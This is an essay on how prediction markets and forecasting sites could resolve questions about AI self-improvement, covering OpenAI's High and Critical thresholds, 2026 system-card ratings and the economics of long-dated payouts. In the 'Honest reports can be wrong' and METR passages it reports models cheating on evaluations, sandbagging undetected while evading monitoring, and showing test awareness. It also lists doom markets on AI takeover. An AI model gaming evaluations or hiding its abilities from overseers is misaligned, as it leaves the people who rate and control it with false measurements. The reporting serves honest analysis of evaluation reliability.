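A question's author can instead let users vote. One Manifold market is about whether six months or fewer will pass between the site's users declaring that AGI exists and declaring that superintelligence does. Each month, users vote in a poll on whether "weak" AGI has arrived, meaning a system that doesn't have to manipulate the physical world. The poll doesn't define AGI further. The period begins in the first month with more YES than NO answers, and a similar poll about superintelligence determines when it ends. When the market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed. The market's creator presents the polls as more scientific than criteria chosen by one person.

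The polls replace one person's definition with the average of many unstated ones. They also measure opinion, which can change when AI hasn't, and traders can vote on the outcome of their own bets. Because the clock starts at the first majority, random variation in who answers can also start it by accident. Suppose 47% of users believe in weak AGI and a random 100 of them answer each month. There is about a 24% chance that more than half will say yes in any one month, and about a 56% chance that this will happen at least once in three months. Requiring two or three consecutive majorities would make an accidental start less likely.

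Metaculus usually leaves the decision to administrators. This worked smoothly for NMorrison's (2023) question, *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?*, which was about language models that software lets act on their own. The question attracted 226 forecasters, who put the chance at 1%. It closed on 30 June and resolved No five days later. But a question that runs for eight weeks at 1% isn't very hard to judge. Commenters on the LessWrong post about ambiguity report that many Metaculus questions still resolve ambiguously, and that technicalities cause some to resolve against the answer most people think is right. An administrator has less reason to favour one side than a creator who owns shares, but also less freedom to resolve the question as it was intended.

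Polymarket pays its judges to agree. When an outcome is disputed, holders of the UMA token stake tokens and vote on it, and the losing side forfeits some of its stake to the winners. Each voter therefore tries to predict the majority. If everyone expects the others to vote for the correct answer, they will vote for it too. But a voter who is 90% sure the correct answer is YES does better by voting NO if they think NO has a 70% chance of winning. Astral Codex Ten reports that the system works most of the time. It had more trouble with a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Zelensky appeared in jackets that some news organisations called suits and others didn't, and voters switched sides several times before settling on NO.

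Polymarket can influence the vote by publishing a clarification, an official statement that UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) describes as essential context for its voters. Some clarifications go beyond the question's literal wording. According to the Polymarket Guide, when a market asked whether two executives at Astronomer would both get divorced, Polymarket said that one of them would count if she was already unmarried when the market opened. In other cases, Polymarket leaves the decision to the voters.

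The system failed in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. According to Astral Codex Ten, a group of YES holders waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office and few people were voting, then pushed for a YES based on an agreement that voters had already rejected in February. An employee recommended NO with two minutes left, too late for voters to change their votes. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to YES, and YES won with 99% of the vote.

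Voting power may also cost little compared with the bets it decides. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten whose friend had tried being a UMA voter said that very few people held most of the tokens, and that one person the commenter considered a bad actor held about 25%. The account is secondhand, but it describes the same conflict of interest as on Manifold, with real money at stake. A vote on recursive self-improvement would be especially easy to sway because Anthropic and OpenAI use the term differently. Voters would have no obvious answer to agree on, and a single confident statement from either company could decide the result.

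## When the outcome depends on what an AI company reports

Most evidence of self-improvement at a leading AI company starts out private, so even a fair judge may have little evidence to use. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?* doubted that OpenAI would tell anyone if GPT-5 began improving itself, because the company had disclosed so little about how it made GPT-4. Outsiders couldn't rule out that GPT-4 was already producing data for its own fine-tuning. For this reason, the post's author, who had also created Manifold's GPT-5 question, accepted that the question might resolve N/A.

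The creator, who also judged the question, slightly suspected that the major labs were working on recursive self-improvement in secret. The creator had a list of experiments that could convince them self-improvement was much harder than they expected, but wouldn't discuss it because they saw no safe way to do so. Traders therefore couldn't find out what would change the creator's mind.

The same beliefs can lead to different fair prices, depending on how the question treats a company's silence. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that a self-improvement loop works, and that OpenAI would reveal a working loop half the time. If silence counts as NO, the fair price is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If silence leads to N/A, Manifold undoes the trades, so only the cases that resolve YES or NO affect the price. Suppose that when there is no loop, convincing evidence of its absence emerges a quarter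 of the time. The chance of YES is then 20% and the chance of NO is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%, so the fair price is 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 57%.

Metaculus avoids this problem by asking forecasters when OpenAI will report that an AI has reached each of two levels of self-improvement, High and Critical. Because the report itself is the event, a self-improvement loop that OpenAI keeps secret doesn't count, but the outcome can be decided without guessing whether one exists.

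### The High and Critical thresholds

Manifold has a copy of the High half of the question, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI Self-improvement?* Its criteria begin "As reported by OpenAI" and refer traders to Metaculus for the details.

Both levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines self-improvement as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

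| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline | The model is capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning fully automated AI R&D. Either of two signs is enough: it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or it causes a generational improvement (such as from OpenAI's o1 to its o3) in one-fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and can sustain this for several months |
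| OpenAI's concern | Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate | New capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for OpenAI's current oversight, including risks to human control of the AI |
| What OpenAI must do | Have security controls that meet its High standard | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

Nobody can observe the High threshold directly, because it compares AI with human assistants whom OpenAI never hired. The baseline also gets harder to use each year, since a researcher who joined in 2026 has no 2024 record at the company. One trader could have argued that OpenAI's three agent-workdays per human workday were already worth more than one assistant per researcher, while another could have argued that an hour of agent time is worth much less than an hour of a good engineer's time. Traders don't have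 to settle that argument, because the question depends on what OpenAI reports.

OpenAI's example of four weeks for the Critical threshold implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At four weeks each, OpenAI would produce about three generations in three months, each as large an advance as o3 was over o1. A company moving at twice its 2024 speed would need about ten weeks per generation. The definition doesn't specify how to measure the size of a generation, or whether to count the time between releases or between training runs.

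A fivefold speedup may not require the full automation that the test is supposed to detect. By Amdahl's law, automating 80% of the research could be enough, so OpenAI could report that a model was capable of recursive self-improvement while people still did a fifth of the work. The other sign, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could appear much earlier or later than the speedup. Either sign is enough, so the question would resolve on whichever OpenAI reported first.

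### The ratings in 2026

OpenAI publishes its ratings in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Three cards from 2026 are relevant to the High question.

| Published | Model | Self-improvement rating |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Below High |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Below High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High |

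In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a new set of self-improvement tests. Models were approaching the top score on one of the old tests, Monorepo-Bench. Another, OPQA, contained some problems that were impossible under the test conditions. If a tenth of a test's problems are impossible, no model can reach a threshold of 95%. Both are good reasons to replace a test, but forecasters who had been following the old scores could no longer extend the trend.

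| New test | What the model has to do | What a high score would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days | Whether it can choose worthwhile experiments |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Whether it can improve anything besides speed |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model on one GPU | Whether it can plan and run the training of a leading model |
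| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small pretrained model in five hours on one GPU | Whether it can beat the version that the model's developers tuned |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems in the style of online competitions | Whether it can do research with no ready-made problem and score |

The scoring rules show some of these limits. NanoGPT's score is the fraction of the original training time that the AI removes, so 0 means no improvement and 1 would mean training takes no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. On PostTrainBench Lite, a model scores 1 whether it matches or beats the developers' instruction-tuned version. The test therefore can't show that an AI builds better models than people do, which some of Manifold's questions about successors require.

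OpenAI also summarised an outside evaluation by METR. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on METR's software tasks, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and METR didn't consider the score a robust measurement. After looking at other test results and incident reports that OpenAI had shared, METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D. That is evidence against a Critical rating, but a model could fall well short of full automation and still meet High, so Manifold's traders couldn't use METR's judgement to check the rating they were betting on.

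In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 78.05% on the debugging test, which is 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI said this was below its "indicative threshold" for High but gave no figure for the threshold in its discussion. With so few tasks, each one is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 41), or about 6.5 points. If the threshold were 80%, solving one more bug would have been enough to reach it. A trader who knew only the score couldn't tell whether the model had missed narrowly or by a lot.

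The same card shows that OpenAI can be more specific. For a Critical-level biology test on how mutations change a protein's function, OpenAI gave a preliminary threshold of 0.60 and said it came from internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. A number like that would be very useful to forecasters, because they could track how close successive models' scores come to it and easily notice any later change to the threshold.

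OpenAI's announcement of its automated research intern that same month didn't necessarily imply a High rating, because an intern that does clearly specified jobs may be less useful than a mid-career engineer. The card's self-improvement section contained no evaluation by METR this time, so it included no outside opinion on either threshold.

OpenAI gave the High rating on 17 November in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, does not. OpenAI based the determination on tests that it groups in the card as evaluations used to assess High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the ratings the next morning, so a resolver could easily find the date.

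Only 75 days separate the two Astra cards. The change in rating may reflect a large advance, but a few more solved bugs could also change a yes-or-no rating. The rating doesn't measure how far past the threshold the new model is. It also isn't evidence that OpenAI has a working self-improvement loop, because a very good assistant would meet the High threshold even if people still made every research decision.

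OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying *externally* that met High, which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company had met it earlier. Metaculus's title refers to "an AI", not to a product, so a report about an internal model would presumably count. But if OpenAI reports ratings only when it releases models, the result depends on the release schedule as well as the technology. The cards appeared 56 and 75 days apart. If a capability arose at a random time in a gap of that length, the next card would appear about four or five weeks later on average. That delay could easily decide a bet with a deadline of 31 December, though it hardly matters for a forecast about 2030.

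### How Manifold's copy should resolve

On 13 December 2025, the three traders on Manifold's copy put the chance of a High rating at 16% "Before H1 2026", 20% "Before H2 2026" and 31% "Before H1 2027", where H1 and H2 are the halves of the year. If these deadlines are read literally, they fall on the first day of each half, so the traders gave an 11% chance (31% − 20%) to the second half of 2026, when OpenAI did report High.

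Read literally, the earliest deadline has a strange price. With 18 days of 2025 left, traders would have been giving OpenAI a 16% chance of reporting High by the end of the year, but only 4% for the next six months. They may have failed to lower an old price, as traders in other small markets seem to have done. Or they may have read "Before H1 2026" as "by the end of H1 2026". Under that reading, they gave the second half of 2026 only 4%, and one of the options resolves differently.

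| Option | Price on 13 December 2025 | Outcome if the deadline is the start of the half-year | Outcome if the deadline is the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before H1 2026 | 16% | NO | NO |
| Before H2 2026 | 20% | NO | YES |
| Before H1 2027 | 31% | YES | YES |

The literal reading is better, because "before" a period usually means before it begins. A trader who bought YES at Ṁ0.20 on the middle option would still have a reason to object. The criteria use an outside document to define the event but rely on a label to define the deadline. A date such as "before 1 July 2026" would have removed the ambiguity. Metaculus avoids this problem because its forecasters predict actual dates. It is unclear whether either site has resolved the question yet.

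The report also came much sooner than the traders expected, so anyone relying on their prices for warning would have had little. The prices implied a 46% chance that OpenAI would report High before January 2028 and a 59% chance before July 2028, which puts the median date in early 2028. They also implied a 28% chance that it wouldn't do so before July 2030. One early result can't show that these forecasts were badly calibrated, and the prices of a market with three traders hardly represent a consensus.

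### What counts as a report

The November rating was easy to recognise because OpenAI stated plainly that the model met the threshold. OpenAI was less direct in the GPT-5.6 card, where it wrote that it was "treating" the three models as High in cybersecurity and biology. A company can treat a model as High because it meets the threshold, or as a precaution because it might. Someone holding YES shares would argue that a precautionary rating counts too.

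An AI company can say that a model might have reached a capability threshold long before it confirms this. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, for example, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It later stated in GPT-6 Astra's card that the model met the Critical threshold. If a Metaculus question had asked when OpenAI would report Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, the resolver would have had to choose between the two dates. The same could well happen with self-improvement, where the evidence is likely to be at least as hard to interpret.

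The cards can change after publication. In the four weeks after publishing GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI revised the alignment section, corrected some health scores because of a misconfigured test, and added appendices on other models. None of the listed changes affected the self-improvement rating. But a similar correction could move a score across a threshold, so a question should specify whether the first published rating stands.

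OpenAI can also change the framework. Before April 2025, self-improvement was part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. Models such as o1 and GPT-4o were rated Low in that category, meaning they could take separate actions when told to. The o3-mini model and the deep research agent were rated Medium. Reaching Medium required either reliably completing varied chains of actions and acquiring resources, such as renting a cloud server, or carrying out clearly specified coding tasks on a small codebase. In version 2, OpenAI split Model Autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It kept thresholds only for self-improvement and moved the other two to a list of risks that needed more research.

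A question about a model reaching High on Model Autonomy would have lost its category that day. The resolver could have used the closest replacement, waited for a rating that would never be published, or cancelled the question. Questions that run to 2030 are likely to have the same problem. If they keep the 2025 definition, OpenAI may stop issuing ratings that use it. If they follow each new version, a trader can be right about the technology and still lose because OpenAI raised the threshold.

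A few sentences in the criteria could deal with most of this. The question could resolve to the date of the first official document in which OpenAI states that a model meets the named threshold. Precautionary ratings and phrases such as "cannot rule out" would not count, and later corrections would not change the resolution. If OpenAI released a new version of the framework, a new level would count only if OpenAI described it as a replacement for the old one. The resolver would still need some judgement in that last case, but traders would know that in advance.

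### Reasons to report early or late

Under the framework, OpenAI makes the decision internally. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the assessment of each risk and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The people who write the thresholds and choose the tests therefore work for a company with a stake in the ratings.

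A High rating for self-improvement seems to add few obligations. It specifically requires security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, while a High rating in cybersecurity also specifically requires safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, against misaligned behaviour by the model. A company that already had the security controls would have little reason to hide a High rating for self-improvement. It might even want to report one early, because investors and customers could take it as proof of a powerful product.

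There is little sign that OpenAI used the November rating this way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as tools for professional work. Its headings cover computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and prices, but not self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, gave it credit for "admitting this rather than dodging". He had expected a model this capable to reach High. He doubted that OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they were most needed.

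OpenAI seems to have far more to lose by reporting Critical, because the framework requires it to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. If executives expected to lose several months to competitors, they would have a strong reason to decide that borderline evidence falls short of the threshold, which is open enough to interpretation to let them. OpenAI could reasonably say, for example, that the faster fall in its pretraining loss since February 2026 doesn't establish a generational improvement or show that a model caused it.

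The cybersecurity precedent suggests that the rule may disrupt OpenAI's work less than the word "halt" implies. The 2025 framework had the same rule for Critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day it published the card rating the model Critical. The rating had led OpenAI to tighten isolation, encrypt saved copies of the model, monitor the model's reasoning and actions, and require alignment tests before internal use. According to OpenAI, work that didn't comply with the new safeguards had to stop until it did.

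This precedent makes a future report of Critical self-improvement more believable, since OpenAI has now reported one Critical rating and carried on. It's an imperfect guide, though, because a company is more likely to get caught underreporting cyber capabilities than self-improvement. Once a model is public, outsiders can find some evidence of its cyber capabilities by testing it on real software, but they can't see how fast OpenAI's research would go without it.

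These incentives affect the price, so traders need to estimate them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a model meets Critical by some deadline. If OpenAI would report it in time in 90% of those cases and never reports it falsely, the question should trade at 27%. If OpenAI would report it in time in only 40% of those cases, the fair price is 12%. For High, the forecaster might also allow for a 5% chance of a premature report in the remaining 70% of cases, which would add 3.5 percentage points.

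Employees involved in a rating can know it before the card comes out, and in a market with three traders, even a small bet by one of those employees could move the price a lot. That would make the price more accurate, but everyone on the other side of the bet would lose money. The risk is lower for questions about an outside event because no single company decides the outcome.

### Honest reports can be wrong

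OpenAI could also misjudge a model unintentionally. Its ratings depend heavily on tests, and a model may perform below its actual ability on a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform strategically, or *sandbag*, without detection when researchers deliberately pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's alignment tests didn't suggest that the model was generally less trustworthy than its predecessor, but the company acknowledged that the model's awareness of being tested limited what those results could show. According to Mowshowitz's account of the November card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

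Cheating can have the opposite effect and make a model look more capable. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 20. It scores 80% if the evaluators miss or accept the cheating, 60% if they count those tasks as failures, and 75% if they drop them (60 ÷ 80). If a rating required 70%, the model would miss it only when the evaluators counted those tasks as failures.

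Under the framework, OpenAI commits to using testing methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assuming the highest performance the model might plausibly have if it weren't sandbagging. The second option makes an early report more likely, because OpenAI would have to rate a model on what it might be able to do. A question that treats OpenAI's rating as final will resolve on that rating even if it is too high or too low. This is sensible if traders understand that they are forecasting the rating, but it makes the question a less reliable guide to what the models can do.

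A question could resolve YES only if an outside evaluator has checked the rating for the same errors and agrees with it. METR would be an obvious choice because it has already considered whether an OpenAI model could fully automate AI research, although its judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on information from OpenAI. Requiring METR's agreement would guard against a premature report by OpenAI but not a late one, and the question might never resolve YES if METR didn't examine the right model.

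The Critical half of Metaculus's question will be harder to forecast than the High half was. In the contents of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI lists tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it lists only tests for High and some additional assessments. Forecasting when OpenAI will report Critical therefore requires guessing how it will test for that level.

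## Payouts that may come late, be worth little or never come

Even if a question has clear criteria, an honest resolver and good evidence, its price can be a poor guide to what traders believe. A bet on an intelligence explosion pays out only after it happens, and a bet against one usually pays out only at the deadline. Four problems can make the winning shares worth less than they seem.

| Problem | Who loses out | Likely effect on the price |
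|---|---|---|
| The trader is dead | YES holders, if the explosion kills people | Down |
| Money matters less after an explosion | YES holders | Down |
| The platform has closed | Everyone, but mostly YES holders if AI caused the closure | Fewer traders, and a lower price if an explosion makes closure likelier |
| The money is tied up for years | Everyone, but mostly holders of the more expensive share | Towards 50%, with mistakes left uncorrected |

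### What money is worth after an explosion

Let *v* be the value of a payout if the answer is YES, relative to the same payout if the answer is NO. If Ṁ100 would do a trader only a fifth as much good after an explosion, *v* is 0.2. A YES share bought at price *c* gains 1 − *c* if the answer is YES and loses *c* if it is NO. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about the average result, therefore breaks even when

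*qv*(1 − *c*) = (1 − *q*)*c*,

where *q* is the trader's probability of YES. Solving for the price gives

*c* = *qv* ÷ (*qv* + 1 − *q*).

With *q* = 30% and *v* = 0.2, the fair price is 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8%. By the same formula, a price of 30% could come from very different beliefs about *q* and *v*.

| *v* | Fair price for a trader who believes 30% | Belief that makes 30% the fair price |
|---|---|---|
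| 0.2 | 8% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 46% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 46% | 18% |
| 5 | 68% | 8% |

If AI made almost everything cheap, extra money would matter less, so *v* would be below 1. For a trader who expects to die in the intelligence explosion, *v* is 0 and a YES share is worthless.

But *v* can also be above 1. Someone who expects AI to take their job might need money most if that happens, and would buy YES shares as insurance. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over human work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In such an economy, a dollar is very valuable just before the technology arrives, but a question that resolves a year afterwards pays out too late to help.

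MalachiteEagle's question about an intelligence explosion stood at 78% in October 2025. If its traders valued mana half as much after an explosion, that price would imply they believed the probability was 88%. If they valued it twice as much, the implied probability would be 64%.

The same uncertainty affects bets for real money. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other bet $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side put up a fifth of the total, so it breaks even at a probability of 20% if *v* is 1. The break-even probability rises to 33% if a dollar is worth half as much in a booming economy, and falls to 11% if it is worth twice as much.

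One bet combines two values of *v*. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. The money would presumably be worth much more to Karnofsky after a catastrophe that left shops open than after a boom, and worth nothing after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

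### Waiting until 2040

Dulaman's three questions about intelligence explosions run until 1 January 2040, about 13 years after December 2026. In that time, money that earns 5% a year elsewhere grows by a factor of 1.05¹³, or 1.886, so a bet has to return more than that to be worth making.

Suppose a trader puts the chance of YES at 10% and the price is 40%. A NO share costs 60 cents and is worth 90 cents on average, a gain of 50%. That sounds excellent, but the same 60 cents would grow by 89% elsewhere. The trader should buy NO only if it costs less than 0.9 ÷ 1.886, or about 48 cents, which means a YES price above 52%. YES is worth buying only below 0.1 ÷ 1.886, or about 5 cents. At any price between about 5% and 52%, the trader gains nothing by betting. In general, for a yearly return *r* and a wait of *T* years, the range runs from

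*q* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T* to 1 − (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T*.

Even a trader who was certain of NO would leave a price of 47% alone.

By the same formula, two people must disagree strongly before both expect to gain from betting against each other. If the YES buyer puts the probability at *q*₁ and the NO buyer puts it at *q*₂, then *q*₁ must be at least 1.886*c* and 1 − *q*₂ must be at least 1.886(1 − *c*). Adding the two conditions gives *q*₁ − *q*₂ ≥ 0.886, so their beliefs must differ by about 89 percentage points. For example, someone at 95% and someone at 5% would both find a bet at 50% barely worthwhile.

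Real traders don't always have to wait until the deadline for their money. They can sell early, so a trader who expects the price to move within a year needs to beat only one year's return on other investments. A YES may also resolve long before the deadline. If an explosion would settle the question in about five years, a trader who puts its probability at 10% would pay up to about 8 cents for YES, while NO buyers would still have to wait until 2040. Some people also bet for fun rather than for the return.

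Delayed payouts do lower prices in real markets. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months a NO share, which paid $1 if he did not, cost about $0.96, presumably because buyers had to wait for the payout. They earned about 4.2% for locking up their money for most of a year. From other nearly certain bets on Polymarket, Gebele and Matthes estimated that traders demanded roughly 3% to 7% a year for waiting. The true figure may be lower, because some doubt about the outcomes probably remained.

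It is less clear how much this distorts long-term forecasts. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) ran markets in which language models traded on events with known probabilities. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years added an average pricing error of only 0.72 percentage points. An earlier study of the exchange Intrade found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Distant events are usually harder to forecast, and the simulation removes that confounding factor. However, two years is much shorter than thirteen, and language models may not trade like people.

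Expecting an intelligence explosion can make waiting for a payout more expensive, because traders may also expect AI to raise the return on other investments. If they expect that return to reach 10% a year, the trader who puts the event's probability at 10% won't bet either way at market prices between 3% and 74%.

### Loans and interest

Platforms can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open bets or by lending traders back some of their stake. The table shows the effect for the same trader, who puts the chance at 10% and must wait 13 years. It assumes that the price stays at what the trader paid, and that the trader invests any interest or loan elsewhere.

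| Terms | Prices at which the trader stays out |
|---|---|
| 5% return elsewhere, no help from the platform | 5% to 52% |
| An interest-free loan of half the stake, repaid at the end | 7% to 38% |
| 3.5% interest on the position | 8% to 29% |
| 4% interest on the position | 8% to 24% |
| 5% interest on the position | None |
| 20% return elsewhere, no help from the platform | 1% to 92% |

Paying interest equal to the return traders could earn elsewhere eliminates the range. In Maresca's simulation, interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait and raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%.

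In December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. The company can change the rate at any time, so nobody can count on it lasting until 2040. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain bets trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket. Interest may be one reason, but the two sites differ in many other ways.

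In March 2026, Polymarket was paying 4% interest on positions, but only for 13 listed events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. A position on a long-term AI question would have earned no interest.

Manifold has tried both interest and loans. It introduced 5% annual interest around the start of 2026 and soon removed it. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) explains that users were creating fake markets to collect the interest, and that the return of daily loans had made it less necessary. Under the rules of April 2026, Manifold lends users 1% to 3% of the value of their positions each day, interest-free. Loans on one market can't exceed 5% of a user's equity (the value of their positions minus what they owe), and a non-subscriber's total loans can't exceed their equity. Subscribers can also borrow at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, but they would lose money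 by borrowing for a bet that earns less.

A market must have more than 10 traders to qualify for loans. Dulaman's questions, which have the longest wait for a payout, had seven, two and one at last count, so they did not qualify.

Loans are also a weaker remedy than interest, because they postpone part of the bettor's cost, while interest compensates them for the wait. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* shows this with a Ṁ100 bet on a fair coin toss a week away. If the bettor values mana 1% less for each day they have to wait, the bet costs them the equivalent of Ṁ6.80 without loans, Ṁ6.60 with daily loans of 1%, and only Ṁ0.07 with daily interest of 1%.

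The cap on total loans also discourages long-term bets, because a loan on a question that ends in 2040 uses up borrowing capacity that could have gone to many shorter bets. In the comments on Manifold's announcement, a trader called Irigi argued that the cap without interest "just pushes people to invest in short term markets". Another, AnonUser, had found a return of over 5% on a three-year market but had nothing left to bet with. AnonUser had been making about Ṁ4,000 a month, more than 3% of a net worth of around Ṁ121,000. With returns like that, almost no price on a 2040 question is wrong enough to be worth correcting. The best traders, whose opinions would improve the price most, therefore have the most reason to stay away.

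Interest doesn't protect traders if the platform closes. In August 2026 two prediction-market startups, Trepa and Fireplace, announced that they were shutting down, according to The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart*. Users had until the end of September to withdraw their money. Even an orderly closure like this ends the forecast, and in a disorderly one traders could lose everything. A 2% yearly chance of losing the stake compounds to 23% over 13 years and widens the original range to between 4% and 63%.

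If Manifold closes, its play money, mana, disappears whether or not it has been bet. The risk of closure therefore gives nobody a reason to hold mana instead of betting it, but it does give people less reason to care about mana at all. The value of mana also depends on what Manifold offers for it, which can change long before 2040. By March 2025, for example, Manifold had shut down its cash-prize contests and returned to pure play money.

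### When the reward is reputation

Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so they have none tied up while they wait for a question to resolve. They forecast mostly for scores and reputation, whose value can also depend on whether the forecast event happens.

The formula for *v* also applies to forecasting scores. If a forecaster cares *v* times as much about their score when the answer is YES, their best report under a standard scoring rule is *qv* ÷ (*qv* + 1 − *q*). Someone who believes 30% but thinks that few people will care about Metaculus after an explosion, with *v* at 0.2, should report 8%. Mana works similarly, because its owners mainly want to be seen to predict well. For some people *v* may be well above 1, because correctly predicting an intelligence explosion would be much more impressive than correctly predicting that nothing would happen.

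An impatient forecaster, unlike the doubtful one, has a reason to overstate the probability of YES. On most of these questions, a YES can pay out early but a NO pays out only at the deadline, so the forecaster values a correct YES more. If a YES would pay out eight years before a NO and the forecaster discounts the future by 5% a year, *v* is 1.05⁸, or about 1.48, and a belief of 10% becomes a report of 14%.

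Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, looked for this pattern in forecasts by 202 Metaculus users. They compared forecasts of events with a fixed date, such as an election result, with forecasts of events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Where the true frequency was 30%, the forecasters gave an average of 32.9% for fixed-date events and 36.4% for events that could happen early. Where it was 70%, they gave 79% for events that could happen early. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts by the same person and adjusted for topic.

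Another habit of thought, such as overestimating how soon things happen, could have the same effect. As evidence against this, Hoga and Lehmann point to a small set of questions that ask whether something will *not* happen, where the forecasts were too low instead of too high. They expect larger distortions on longer questions, though half of the forecasts they studied covered less than four months.

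The same impatience shifts the whole forecast distribution earlier on "when" questions. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event will happen within the next 13 years, with every date equally likely. Their actual median is 6.5 years away, but with an annual discount rate of 5%, they do best by reporting about 5.5 years.

Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. A site could increase later rewards, but it would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. It could correct the forecasts afterwards, but it would need to know exactly how people distort them. It could abolish rewards, but forecasters would lose the incentive to be accurate. The simplest remedy is to score everyone on a fixed date, whichever way the event turns out. They think this is best for most subjects, but for questions about an intelligence explosion it has an extra drawback, because people who correctly said YES would have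 to wait through the explosion to get their scores.

### Doom markets

Payouts are most obviously a problem when YES means that everyone is dead. *AI Doom Markets*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Kendiukhov, lists several such questions on Manifold. One asks how AI will kill everyone if it does, and its leading answer was a slow takeover of resources, with an engineered pandemic second. A reader replied that many of these markets are really "mana-weighted polls" because traders can't benefit from a YES. The post also lists some questions that people could live to see resolved, such as whether Eliezer Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year.

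Two prices from September 2024 show how little can be learned from these markets. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* linked to two questions about whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. The ordinary version stood at 7%, while the version that would resolve N/A in 2027 stood at 12%.

In the ordinary version, a trader who was certain that humanity would survive could buy NO for Ṁ0.93 and collect Ṁ1 in 2030. That return of about 1.4% a year is too small to interest most traders, so the price could be 7% even if nobody believed in doom. The N/A version lacked even that incentive. Traders would get their mana back if people survived until 2027 and nobody would collect if they didn't, so the 12% was purely an opinion.

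Questions about recursive self-improvement can resolve YES without anyone dying, so they should be less affected. But some people believe that once an AI can do research as well as the best human researchers, humanity may no longer be able to stop it. In their view, a question that tests for such an AI can resolve YES only when it may already be too late to stop the AI.

A forecast is supposed to help before the event, so a high price in 2028 could be a useful warning whether or not anyone gets paid in 2032. But if the people who expect the worst also expect their winnings to be useless, they have no reason to push the price up, and it will be too low when a warning is most needed.

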